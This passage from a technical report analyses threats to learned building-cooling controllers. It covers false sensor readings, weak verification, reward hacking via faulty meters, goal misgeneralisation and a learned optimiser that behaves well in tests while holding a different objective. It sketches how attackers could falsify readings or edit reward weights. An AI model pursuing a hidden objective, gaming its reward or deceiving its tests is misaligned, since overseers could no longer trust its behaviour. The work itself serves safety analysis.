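"The inputs" to a controller can mean four different things, and a threat model has to keep them apart.

| Set of inputs | What determines it | Example at the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Representable | The data format | A supply temperature of 400°F |
| Physically reachable | The plant, the weather and the state of the sensors | A humid evening with two chillers out of service |
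| Seen in training | What happened while the plant was keeping records | A mild afternoon under the old rules |
| Producible by an attacker | The attacker's access and any checks on the readings | A true set of readings with one thermometer changed |

The training set leaves out most of the plant's reachable states. It can also contain readings that no true state would produce. Luo and colleagues found that the historical records contained physically implausible values, sudden jumps, readings from sensors stuck on one value, and measurements in different units from the limits meant to constrain them.

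The attacker's set depends on what the plant is doing at the time. If the true readings are $s$ and the attacker can write to the measurements in a group $C$, the attacker can produce

$$A(s) = \{\, s' : s'_i = s_i \ \text{ for every measurement } i \text{ outside } C \,\}$$

The attacker can change only one of the 50 numbers if $C$ contains one thermometer, but can produce any input the data format allows if $C$ contains all 50.

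### Does physics rule most of them out?

Most of the $10^{15}$ combinations will never occur naturally. Hot weather, a heavy load and high power use tend to occur together, and a running chiller doesn't send out water warmer than it took in. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that physics also greatly limits attackers, since someone attacking a drone can't suspend gravity or make an obstacle appear from nowhere.

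This is a good argument about attackers who push the real system around, which is the kind that Xiong and colleagues study. Someone who writes false sensor values doesn't have to move any water, so physics limits that person only if a program checks the readings against each other. A cooling plant could use a heat balance for this. The heat that the chilled water brings from the building each second is

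$$Q = c\,\dot m\,(T_{\text{return}} - T_{\text{supply}})$$

where $\dot m$ is the flow of water and $c$ is the heat needed to warm a unit of water by one degree. The water going to the cooling towers should carry away $Q$ plus the heat from the compressors' electricity. If the two sides disagree by more than some tolerance, at least one reading is wrong.

The tolerance is hard to set because it would have to allow for ordinary sensor errors, which could be as large as 2°F at BCOOLER's plant. If the water returns at 55°F and leaves at 45°F, an error of that size in one thermometer changes $Q$ by 20%. An attacker who can write to several sensors can also choose values that balance. The check still helps, because the attacker must reach more sensors and understand how they relate.

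### What the old records left out

Luo and colleagues began with less than a year of records from the old Sequence of Operations. Its rules always gave the same action in the same situation, and many of their settings never changed. The records covered a range of weather and loads but very few actions.

Networks trained on records from cooling systems run by fixed rules often ignored the control actions and predicted energy use from the sensor readings alone. Their prediction error was still low. If the condenser water setpoint never changes, it can't explain any variation in power use, so ignoring it doesn't increase a network's error. Testing on more records from the same rules wouldn't expose the fault, because the setpoint is constant there too.

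The fault matters as soon as the network has to choose. Prediction error measures how far $\hat y(s,a)$, the predicted energy use in situation $s$ after action $a$, lies from the true value for the pairs in the records. BCOOLER's choice depended on the difference

$$\hat y(s,a) - \hat y(s,a')$$

between two actions in the same situation, and the old rules had tried only one of them. For a network that ignores actions, this difference is always zero. Every candidate gets the same score, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

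The team found the fault with sensitivity tests, which check a model against known relationships and later became the main basis for choosing which models to deploy. They took a recorded situation, changed one action, kept everything else fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with the change they expected. One test moved the chillers' setpoint half a degree up or down from 42°F. With early versions of the networks, the predictions didn't change at all in such tests. The expected changes came from cooling engineers, and the team confirmed them in the records. In hours with similar outdoor conditions, for example, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts) but less at 800 tons.

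To fix this, the team reduced the number of readings the networks could use and gave different predictions their own sets of inputs, accepting that this sometimes increased prediction error. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, although the pumps draw a lot of power. The team then discarded the data recorded under the old rules, which outnumbered the new data about ten to one, and trained only on data from BCOOLER's operation, including its deliberate experiments. They had no time to test each remedy separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

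*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem four years later in a hotel simulator, which predicted how a room would respond by looking up similar moments in the hotel's records. The hotel's ordinary controls open a cooling valve when a room is hot, so hot rooms and open valves appear together in the records. For some rooms, the simulator reproduced this association instead of the valve's cooling effect. For most, moving the valve had no effect on the simulated temperature. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, although it rose in the raw records.

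Ali and colleagues dropped the simulator and now train directly on the recorded sequences, which they consider always right about cause and effect. Each record accurately shows what followed the action the plant took, but BCOOLER's networks show that a model can fit such records well and still fail to capture the action's effect.

Sensitivity tests vary the actions around recorded situations, so they also can't show how the controller would respond to an unrecorded combination of readings, and this limit matters for security.

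### Drift and sudden jumps

An envelope can also go out of date. In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and drift is a gradual shift. BCOOLER's plants had both gradual and sudden shifts. Scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up in a chiller's heat exchanger over months or years and make it less efficient, until someone cleans it and the efficiency jumps. Temperature sensors drift until a technician recalibrates them, and then their readings jump. The software that turned BCOOLER's actions into commands for the equipment also changed several times during the live experiments.

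After a sensor is recalibrated, the same reading refers to a different water temperature. Cleaning changes how the plant responds, even though the readings mean what they did before. A range check would catch neither change, since every reading stays plausible.

BCOOLER learned to correct for a 2°F disagreement between two sensors, so routine maintenance could cause harm. If a technician recalibrated whichever sensor was wrong, the learned setpoint of 47°F would produce a master reading of 47°F, two degrees over the limit. Nightly retraining would correct this only gradually, because after three months of operation one new day adds about 1% to the training data, and the rest would still contain the old offset. The networks might recognise the change sooner from other readings, but nobody has tested that.

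Running a controller without letting it act is an easy way to find gaps between its training data and live conditions. Since September 2026, the hotel controller has been in shadow mode on 104 units, computing commands that the building doesn't carry out. In the live data, the fans of the units that cool individual rooms were off in 23% of the control cycles, whereas they were always on in the training records.

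### What a proof can cover

Engineers can also try to prove that a property holds for infinitely many inputs at once, but learned controllers rarely come with such proofs. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, identifies the lack of guarantees as an obstacle, which arises because training usually discourages constraint violations only through penalties in the reward.

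Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a widely used tool for this. It tries to prove statements of the form

$$F(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in B$$

Here $B$ is a box, so each input has a lower and an upper limit, and $F$ is positive whenever the requirement holds. For the cooling plant, $F$ could be 45°F minus the predicted supply temperature. The tool first searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it calculates a number that $F$ cannot fall below anywhere in the box. If that number is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece, until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. To cover false readings, engineers can add the error $\delta$ as a further input, with $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon_i$ for each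 measurement. The resulting proof is a robustness certificate, which covers only errors up to the chosen limits.

In a feedback loop, the proof also has to follow the plant over time. If $X_t$ is the set of all states the plant could be in after $t$ steps, starting anywhere in an initial set $X_0$, and $U_t$ is the set of unsafe states, the plant is safe for $T$ steps if

$$X_t \cap U_t = \varnothing \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

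Computing $X_t$ exactly is usually impossible, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because $X_t$ itself may not contain one.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared their own tool with five others on 12 standard problems, with plants of 2 to 12 state variables and controllers of 50 to 512 neurons. The requirement was true in eight problems. Their tool proved the requirement in six of these, and no tool proved it in the other two.

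| Problem | State variables | Neurons | Result with their tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Steering a wheeled vehicle | 4 | 500 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | Proved in 865 seconds |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 192 | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | Inconclusive |

Akinwande and colleagues also studied an image-based emergency braking system whose states earlier researchers had divided into 10,000 cells, leaving 3,868 undecided. They settled 1,116 of these, nearly all with a simple argument about stopping distance that required no analysis of the network. More than a quarter of the 10,000 cells remain undecided.

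Proof methods have improved quickly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) reports proofs up to 10,000 times faster than with an older solver, but *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) still puts the practical limit for closed-loop proofs at hundreds of neurons. BCOOLER's published dimensions imply roughly 65,000 neurons across its ten networks, and it also searched over 100,000 candidates. It had no model of the plant that a proof could use.

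Where a plant model exists, the proof applies to the model rather than the physical plant. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a drone's equations with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone. This makes the proof easier but leaves open how closely the network matches the drone. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct models of the environment among the field's open problems, along with scale and the range of properties that engineers can express.

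The result also depends on the size of the box. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds of driving, from starting speeds for the following car that differ by less than 1%. Making the box larger loosens the calculated bounds, and with simple methods they often become vacuous on large sets, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). For example, a guarantee that the water will stay between −50 and 200°F is true but too loose to be useful. A team can usually prove something about a small box around its training data, but an attacker may choose inputs outside that box.

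### A certificate for eight simulated houses

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd et al., 2026) comes closest to certifying a system like BCOOLER. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and uses 84 inputs to choose heating and cooling setpoints for eight zones. The goal was to prove that every zone stays between 20 and 26°C.

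The proof shows that if every possible state lies close enough to a recorded one, the temperature that follows can differ from the recorded temperature by at most a buffer $r$, calculated as 0.997°C. The certificate requires $r$ to be less than 3°C, half the width of the comfort band, and every recorded temperature to stay at least $r$ inside the band. The policy is reported to pass with a margin of 2.003°C.

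The margin is 3 minus 0.997, which is the slack in the first requirement, not the distance between the room temperatures and the limit. For the second requirement, the paper shows that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26°C, but its theorem requires them to stay between 20.997 and 25.003°C.

The more serious problem is that the recorded data may not cover every state the controller could meet. Ziadi and colleagues measured how far each recorded point was from its nearest neighbour, and the largest distance was about 0.003. This shows that each recorded point is close to another, but not that every possible state is close to a recorded one. Records from January and July alone could pass the same test. If each input runs from 0 to 1, covering just three of the 84 inputs this closely would take more than nine million points, and a simulated year supplies 52,560. Physics may confine the real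 states to a small part of that space, but false readings can fall outside it. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is only as good as its estimates and the conditions they cover. The certified policy also put 99% of its weight on comfort, and the study's headline energy saving of 27.6% came from a different controller that has no certificate.

### Average failures and worst cases

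When a proof is out of reach, teams run simulations. Random disturbance tests, such as the drone flights in different winds, estimate

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,F(x) \le 0\,]$$

which is the share of failures if conditions follow an assumed distribution $D$. A worst-case search looks for the input in $B$ that makes $F(x)$ smallest, and $D$ plays no part in it. Suppose a controller fails only when six readings each lie in a particular tenth of their range. Independent random draws would find this about once in a million tries. An attacker who knew the six values and could write to those sensors would need one.

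Xiong and colleagues measured the difference on simulated machines. They shifted the starting state slightly, either at random or with a search that used the results of earlier runs to choose the next shift. The search needed no access to the controller's weights. The table gives the share of runs that became unsafe.

| Simulated system | Random shifts | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 flight controller | 0.01% | 2.60% |
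| Line of four cars | 0.01% | 3.82% |
| Pendulum | 0.03% | 8.72% |
| Hopping robot (one of three controllers) | 1.71% | 1.97% |

A team that ran 1,000 random tests on the F-16 controller would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The search keeps returning to regions where it has found trouble, so its 2.60% is not a probability of failure in flight. The search is useful because it finds failing cases that engineers can study and fix. It added little for the hopping robot.

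Some statistical methods attach a guarantee to a set of tests, but these also depend on $D$. The most common, conformal prediction, assumes that the test data and the data seen in use are exchangeable. Feedback often breaks this assumption, because a controller's actions change the readings it gets next.

### Writing assumptions instead of inputs

A threat model can list the assumptions about inputs that must hold for the evidence about the controller to apply, even though it can't list every input. Each assumption needs a monitor that can detect when it fails and a response agreed in advance. The list for BCOOLER might begin like this:

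| Assumption | Monitor | Response when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures, flows and power fit the heat balance | Recalculate the balance every five minutes | Return to the old rules and keep the records out of training |
| Each chiller's sensor keeps its usual offset from the master sensor | Compare the two when one chiller runs alone | Check both with a portable thermometer |
| Conditions resemble the training data | Measure the distance to the nearest records and the disagreement among the ten networks | Return to the old rules |
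| The equipment responds as it did in training | Compare predicted and measured power after fifteen minutes | Look for fouling, recent maintenance or interference before retraining |
| Every reading is recent | Check its time stamp | Stop relying on that sensor |
| The networks respond sensibly to actions | Run the sensitivity tests every night | Keep the previous day's networks |

Luo and colleagues compared two sensors when a single chiller was running, since both then measure nearly the same water. Their software filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings, so someone who briefly blocked a sensor could make their controller, BCOOLER, act on an old value. They noticed some other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or when the building took control away from it.

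A monitor is weak if it uses only data that the attacker can write, which is why the table includes the portable thermometer. Disagreement among the ten networks is also an imperfect signal, because they all learned from the same records and can agree on a wrong answer. An attacker with a copy of the networks could search for readings that make them do so. A check that runs every five minutes and raises a false alarm once in a thousand runs will raise about two a week, and operators may start to ignore it.

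The hotel system has the most detailed published set of such checks. Its temperature forecaster learns from every five-minute cycle, so Ali and colleagues replace missing readings with the unit's usual value for that time of day, clip implausible ones, and limit how far a single cycle can change the model. After three recorded spikes of 3 to 5°C, the forecasts settled within one to nine cycles. The limit applies to each cycle separately, so someone who sent slightly false but plausible readings all day would change the model slightly in the same direction 288 times. A separate monitor for the valve controller will return a unit to shadow mode when its measured violation rate reaches 60%. That threshold may be acceptable for a hotel room during a pilot, but the clinic would need a much lower one.

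## Why the controller's objective is hard to specify in advance

A violation rate, such as the 60% that would return a hotel unit to shadow mode, is only as good as the limits people write for it. A controller's objective can mean four things. The first is what the operator wants: a comfortable clinic, equipment that lasts and a lower electricity bill. The second is the reward the designers write, which for BCOOLER was minus the energy the plant used. The third is the set of constraints they write, which the controller is supposed to meet however much energy that takes. The fourth is the learned objective, the result that the trained program's behaviour actually tends to bring about.

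The reward and the constraints may leave out something the operator wants. Once somebody notices the omission, an engineer can correct it by editing a file. The controller may also learn an objective that differs from everything the designers wrote, and an engineer can't correct that objective the same way because it isn't written in any file.

### Limits that managers could recognise but not list

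Luo and colleagues wrote BCOOLER's task as a constrained optimisation:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y \quad\text{and}\quad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

The objective is to maximise the expected return, where $x$ and $y$ are the lowest and highest permitted values of the command $a_t$. The function $c$ summarises a measurement over the steps up to $T_c$, for instance as the highest supply temperature, and $u$ is its limit, such as 45°F. BCOOLER chose the commands, so it could guarantee that it met its 59 constraints on them, but it could only predict whether it would meet its 24 constraints on measurements.

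The building's managers could tell whether a given situation was wrong, but they could not list every such situation beforehand, and nobody had ever asked them to express their limits mathematically. The limits they drew up with the team and Trane turned out to be too strict in places. At some steps the limits conflicted and left BCOOLER, the learned controller, with no permitted action, so control went back to the old rules, known as the Sequence of Operations. At other times the old rules took actions that BCOOLER's limits ruled out. The old rules also broke some of the stated limits about as often as BCOOLER did. The team worked with Trane to relax the limits that were too tight.

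Whether the controller broke a limit on a given day was therefore weak evidence of whether it had operated safely. A limit that is too tight is also easier to notice than a missing one, because the controller stops acting or misses an obvious saving. A missing limit has no symptom until the controller finds a saving that somebody objects to.

Loose and contradictory limits also matter for security. Someone with permission to edit the configuration file could relax a limit, and the edit would look like those the engineers made for good reasons. One of BCOOLER's temperature limits depended on six other quantities through nested minimums and maximums. Some of the six were live measurements, so anyone who could falsify them could change the limit without editing the file.

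The program that ran also solved a simpler problem than the one in the formula. Because it considered only the next fifteen minutes, it treated postponed energy use as energy saved. When chillers do less work now, heat stays in the building and they have to remove it later. The supply temperature limit restricted this postponement, and trials on alternate whole days would have counted most of the postponed energy, so postponement probably explains little of the 9% and 13% savings. With looser limits, a controller with the same fifteen-minute horizon could score very well while increasing its owner's energy bill.

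### Putting a price on comfort

Designers can also put a price on each violation. Luo and colleagues decided against this because they found it very hard to establish what the prices should be. Research on building control usually does it anyway, with a reward of the form

$$r_t = -\ell_t - w\,c_t$$

where $\ell_t$ is the energy used, $c_t$ is the number of degrees by which the room is outside its comfort range, and $w$ is a weight that the designers choose.

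In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and tested twelve values of the weight $w$, between 0.02 and 2, on two reinforcement-learning algorithms and a model predictive controller. At the lowest weights, the best policy under the specified reward was not to heat at all, which left the house about 7°C outside its comfort range on average over the fortnight. The model predictive controller went from no heating to some heating between weights of 0.07 and 0.11. At a weight of 2, the three controllers differed in energy use by at most 2%.

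A team that examines the algorithm and treats the weight as a detail is therefore examining the wrong thing. The weight is also a single number in a file, so someone could turn off the heating by lowering it slightly, without changing any code. Many designers seem to choose it informally. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures, with weights chosen by trial.

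Making comfort a hard constraint didn't remove the problem. No controller could keep the house within its range at every step, because a run could start outside the range and the house had no cooling, so the constraint became a very large weight on comfort. Compared with a weight of 2, the very large weight increased energy use by 7% for the model predictive controller and about 30% for the learned ones, and all of them still broke the limits at times. The study covers one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, so the percentages won't carry over to a chiller plant, but a plant could easily have constraints that can't be met, as happened with BCOOLER's contradictory limits.

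The shape of a penalty matters as well as its weight. Ali and colleagues gave their hotel controller no bonus for using less energy than its target, because it would have rewarded keeping the cooling valve closed while the room overheated. Their discomfort penalty reached its maximum at 2°C from the target temperature, so it was the same whether the room was two or five degrees too warm. In one simulated run, between 11% and 51% of the steps were beyond 2°C, where the discomfort penalty could not guide training toward a better temperature.

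*Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes another published reward, in which the comfort term is zero whenever the building is unoccupied, whatever the temperature. This is reasonable for an office, but a clinic that stores medicines overnight would need a separate temperature limit, which a designer who copied the office's reward might not think to add. Copying a reward causes trouble even when its terms are right because, according to *Building2Building* (2026), one set of weights can hardly express the same trade-off across thousands of buildings. The reward in that paper therefore scales each term to the building and to the performance of a baseline controller.

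### Rewards that depend on a faulty meter

A reward can be well written and still go wrong because the controller receives a measurement of it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define reward hacking as a change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ for which

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

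$J_R$ is the expected return according to the reward the controller receives, and $J_{R^*}$ is the expected return according to the reward the designers intended. The new policy has a higher $J_R$ but a lower $J_{R^*}$ than the old one.

They tested this on three simulated machines, adding a false bonus to each one's reward. A four-legged robot, for example, received extra reward when it hit the ground hard while moving forward, as if a motion sensor had overloaded. Random movement rarely triggered the bonuses, but ordinary learning algorithms found them, and the machines performed worse at their real tasks.

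If a cooling plant's power meter under-reads whenever two pumps start together, a controller trained to reduce metered power would be rewarded for starting them together. An attacker with access to the meter could choose the state in which it under-reads, and the next few nights of training would steer the plant towards that state. An occasional meter error is also harder to notice than a constant one.

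Opryshko and colleagues' remedy is to screen suspicious records before the controller learns from them. The software trains one copy of the controller with the new record and another without it, scores both using the reward learned so far, and discards the record if learning from it lowers the score. On all three machines, this gave results comparable to training on the true reward. But the method needs a first batch of records free of the fault, and the main experiments scored the copies in the simulator itself. BCOOLER had no simulator and no assurance that its early records were free of such faults.

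*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, including systems that met the stated objective without doing the intended task and others that broke constraints their developers had thought secure. The collection shows that such failures occur in many branches of machine learning. It can't show how often a typical controller fails this way, because the researchers chose the accounts for being surprising.

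### Several objectives can fit the same training record

Even if the reward, the constraints and the meters are all correct, an analyst may be unable to infer the controller's behaviour from them. Suppose that several different objectives can produce the same behaviour in training, and that ordinary operation or an attacker can create conditions in which those objectives call for different actions. Then good results in training don't show which objective the controller learned, and the reward is a poor guide to its behaviour in the new conditions.

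BCOOLER's savings came partly from colder condenser water. If a policy network were trained only in mild weather, when colder condenser water always lowered total energy use, "use less energy" and "make the condenser water cold" would fit its training data equally well. On a hot, humid evening, when the towers can barely cool the water further, a network pursuing the second objective would waste energy by running the fans hard.

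*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what the reward measured. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. The researchers consider goal misgeneralisation potentially worse than incompetence, because a competent agent can reach harmful states that a confused one would reach only by accident.

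In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the last fifth of the level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results count against the more pessimistic versions of the argument, but the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had built the ambiguity themselves. BCOOLER's deliberate experiments varied its commands and so could separate objectives that differ over commands, but they could not vary the weather.

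More recent evidence comes from physical robots. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls had happened more often in front of a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded in 44% of attempts. Success rose to 84% after the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data. The training used no reward, so the ambiguity came from the data alone. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in robots that take spoken or written instructions, and notes that more data helps only if it varies the relevant feature. The records of the old rules at BCOOLER's sites lacked this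 variation in actions.

Changing the training method may also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training maximises average reward over environments, but not when it minimises worst-case regret. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy for each environment. In simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that the proof assumes. They also need a simulator that can generate the difficult environments.

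*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues, without experiments, that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective. It attributes the shortfall to three sources of error, all above zero in practice: the model can't represent the ideal solution, the data are finite, and training stops early. The claim is true, but it doesn't establish the size of the shortfall, which could be as small as a chiller setpoint 0.1°F from ideal. For a plant, the finite data probably matter most, because they can leave out whole seasons.

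The first premise therefore has good support, including evidence from real machines. The second is easy to accept for weather and for anyone who can alter a reading, but it doesn't establish how far the objectives diverge or how much harm follows. Both depend on the plant, and the permitted range of commands also limits the harm.

### Does a small network have an objective?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised a related worry that training could produce an optimiser whose internal objective differs from the reward. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. If every door in the training mazes is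 red, for example, a model rewarded for reaching doors might search for routes to red things. Hubinger said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that this would matter because much of the selection behind the model's output would then depend on a criterion that nobody had chosen.

An engineer might object that a small policy network has behaviour but no objective, because it turns 50 readings into 12 setpoints in a single pass of arithmetic, and that talk of what it "pursues" adds confusion. Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this. They note that any object, even a brick, has a trivial objective of behaving as it does, and that knowing this is useless. Langosco and colleagues also say that goal misgeneralisation does not require internal search.

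The word "goal" can still be useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody has tested. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a program moving through a small grid was heading for some goal rather than following an arbitrary rule. It was 0.9999 for a program that reliably went to the wrong place, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for anything larger than toy examples.

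In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs, nearly all of which its reward had never covered. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with the 50% expected if the agents had no consistent preferences.

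Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Ali and colleagues' nightly learner starts from an older policy, trained in the faulty simulator they later dropped, and penalises actions that differ from that policy's. Any errors the older policy learned in that simulator could persist in the same way, but nobody has checked whether they do.

Other findings support the sceptical engineer. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it every time, so even the parts of one small network did not all share a single objective. Preferences are also harder to see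 with continuous setpoints than in mazes with distinct objects.

A cooling controller's learned objective is best treated as a hypothesis about its behaviour. For example, engineers can test the claim that the controller makes condenser water cold even when that wastes energy, whether or not the network contains anything resembling a goal. If no short description predicts the setpoints, sceptics are right that "objective" is the wrong word, but the plant is no safer, because engineers then have even less idea what the controller will do in unfamiliar conditions.

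### Searching for the model's mistakes

The sceptic's reply doesn't apply to BCOOLER, which was an optimiser by design. Its search through about 100,000 candidate actions used a criterion that anyone could read:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\ \big(\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\big) \quad\text{among actions with}\quad \mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

For each candidate, $\mu_E$ is the mean of the ten networks' energy predictions and $\sigma_E$ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree. $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same quantities for a constrained measurement. The signs reverse for a lower limit. The team set $\alpha$ to 1.

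The criterion uses predicted energy rather than actual energy, and searching for the lowest prediction widens the gap between them. Suppose all 100,000 candidates would really use 500 kW, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 kW. The lowest of 100,000 such errors is, on average, about 4.4 standard deviations below zero, so the search would return a candidate with a predicted use of about 456 kW. The 44 kW saving would be false, even though each prediction is unbiased on its own.

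Real candidates differ in their true energy use, so part of a predicted saving is usually real. If that use also varied with a standard deviation of 10 kW, the candidate with the best prediction would seem 62 kW better than average but would actually be about 31 kW better. The search is still worth running, but an average error measured on past records greatly understates how wrong the networks will be about the action the search picks. The same applies to the limits, because an action that wrongly appears to keep the water cold enough does less cooling and so will often appear to use less energy.

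The figure of 4.4 is an upper estimate for BCOOLER because its errors were not independent. All candidates at a given step share the same 50 readings, so a network's error in accounting for the weather tends to shift all their predictions by a similar amount, leaving their order unchanged. Two candidates that differ by half a degree also get nearly the same prediction, with nearly the same error. If 90% of the error variance were common to all candidates, the false saving would fall from 44 to 14 kW. But correlated errors can also affect a whole group of similar settings, such as those with an unusual number of pumps, and the search can then return to that group every five minutes.

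BCOOLER's penalty for disagreement between its ten networks helps with settings that the records rarely contain. BCOOLER adds the disagreement to the predicted energy use and prefers the candidate with the lowest score. It would therefore choose a candidate with a predicted use of 480 kW and a disagreement of 5 kW, which scores 485, over one with a prediction of 470 kW and a disagreement of 25 kW, which scores 495. The penalty doesn't change the ranking when the networks disagree equally about every candidate, since it adds the same amount to each score. It also misses errors that all ten networks share. In its deliberate experiments, BCOOLER rewarded disagreement about energy use instead of penalising it, but kept the cautious check on the limits.

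Daily retraining corrects some of these mistakes. When the search picks a setting that uses more energy than predicted, the true energy use enters the records, and the next day's networks can learn from it. A setting whose energy use is overestimated may go untried for months. Luo and colleagues describe no damage from such errors, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly counts the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad rollout.

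Controllers without an explicit search can also exploit model error, because training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated value. In a replay of sixty days of hotel records, Ali and colleagues' first nightly learner ended up with valve positions 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the existing controls, where the records provided little support for its estimates. They added a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the deployed policy's action, so a departure of 20 points is penalised four times as much as one of 10. The penalty keeps the policy close to actions with known results but also makes large improvements harder to find.

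### Entering the controller as a source of harm

None of the six STRIDE threat types covers a controller that does damage using only its own permissions. These failures fit better in a table like the one for unsafe control actions, with the flaw in the objective listed first, followed by the ways it could cause damage.

| Flaw in the objective | Accidental trigger | Deliberate trigger |
|---|---|---|
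| No limit protects the clinic's medicines at night | A warm night with the building empty | Someone with access to the configuration file deletes the limit |
| The reward depends on a power meter | The meter under-reads in one state | Someone with access to the meter chooses the state |
| The policy makes condenser water cold even when that wastes energy | Humid weather that the records lack | Someone with access to the roof obstructs the towers |
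| The search favours settings whose energy use the networks underestimate | Few records of those settings | Someone with access to the historian alters the records |

Some engineers would go further and treat the controller as an adversary. A search over 100,000 actions resembles an attacker more than a random fault, because it finds the rare cases in which the model is wrong. If a guard blocks one low-energy setting, the search returns the next lowest. With its 12 commands, BCOOLER could do the same things to the building as someone with a stolen password for the setpoint channel, and limits placed outside the controller would help against both.

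One objection to treating the controller as an attacker is that an attacker tries to cause harm and the controller doesn't. An attacker who wanted to damage a compressor might set the water to 40°F on a mild October day. BCOOLER's search would rarely choose that setting, because very cold water takes more energy to produce. If the team assumes malice, it will treat every harmful combination of commands as equally urgent and may spend its budget on combinations the search would almost never select. After an incident, it may also look for an intruder or a motive when the cause was a missing line in a file.

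It makes more sense to list the controller with its actual criterion, here low predicted energy, than to assume malice, because the team can then rank harmful states by that criterion. The team would start with the harmful states predicted to use little energy, which are warm water, low flow and too few pumps.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned optimiser that represents its training objective well enough to satisfy it during training while holding a different objective. Its good behaviour in tests would be misleading, as a human adversary's would be. This is very unlikely for a controller like BCOOLER, because none of its 62 inputs described its training or its tests. But a language model that reads maintenance notes could come across a schedule of its own tests, so a team that puts one in charge of setpoints should not rule out this possibility because of BCOOLER's record.

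## Limits placed between the controller and the equipment

Engineers who can't predict what a controller will do in unfamiliar conditions can still limit which of its commands reach the equipment. They can do this with a guard, a separate check that can alter, block or replace commands. Some engineers argue that a good enough guard makes the controller's internals unimportant.

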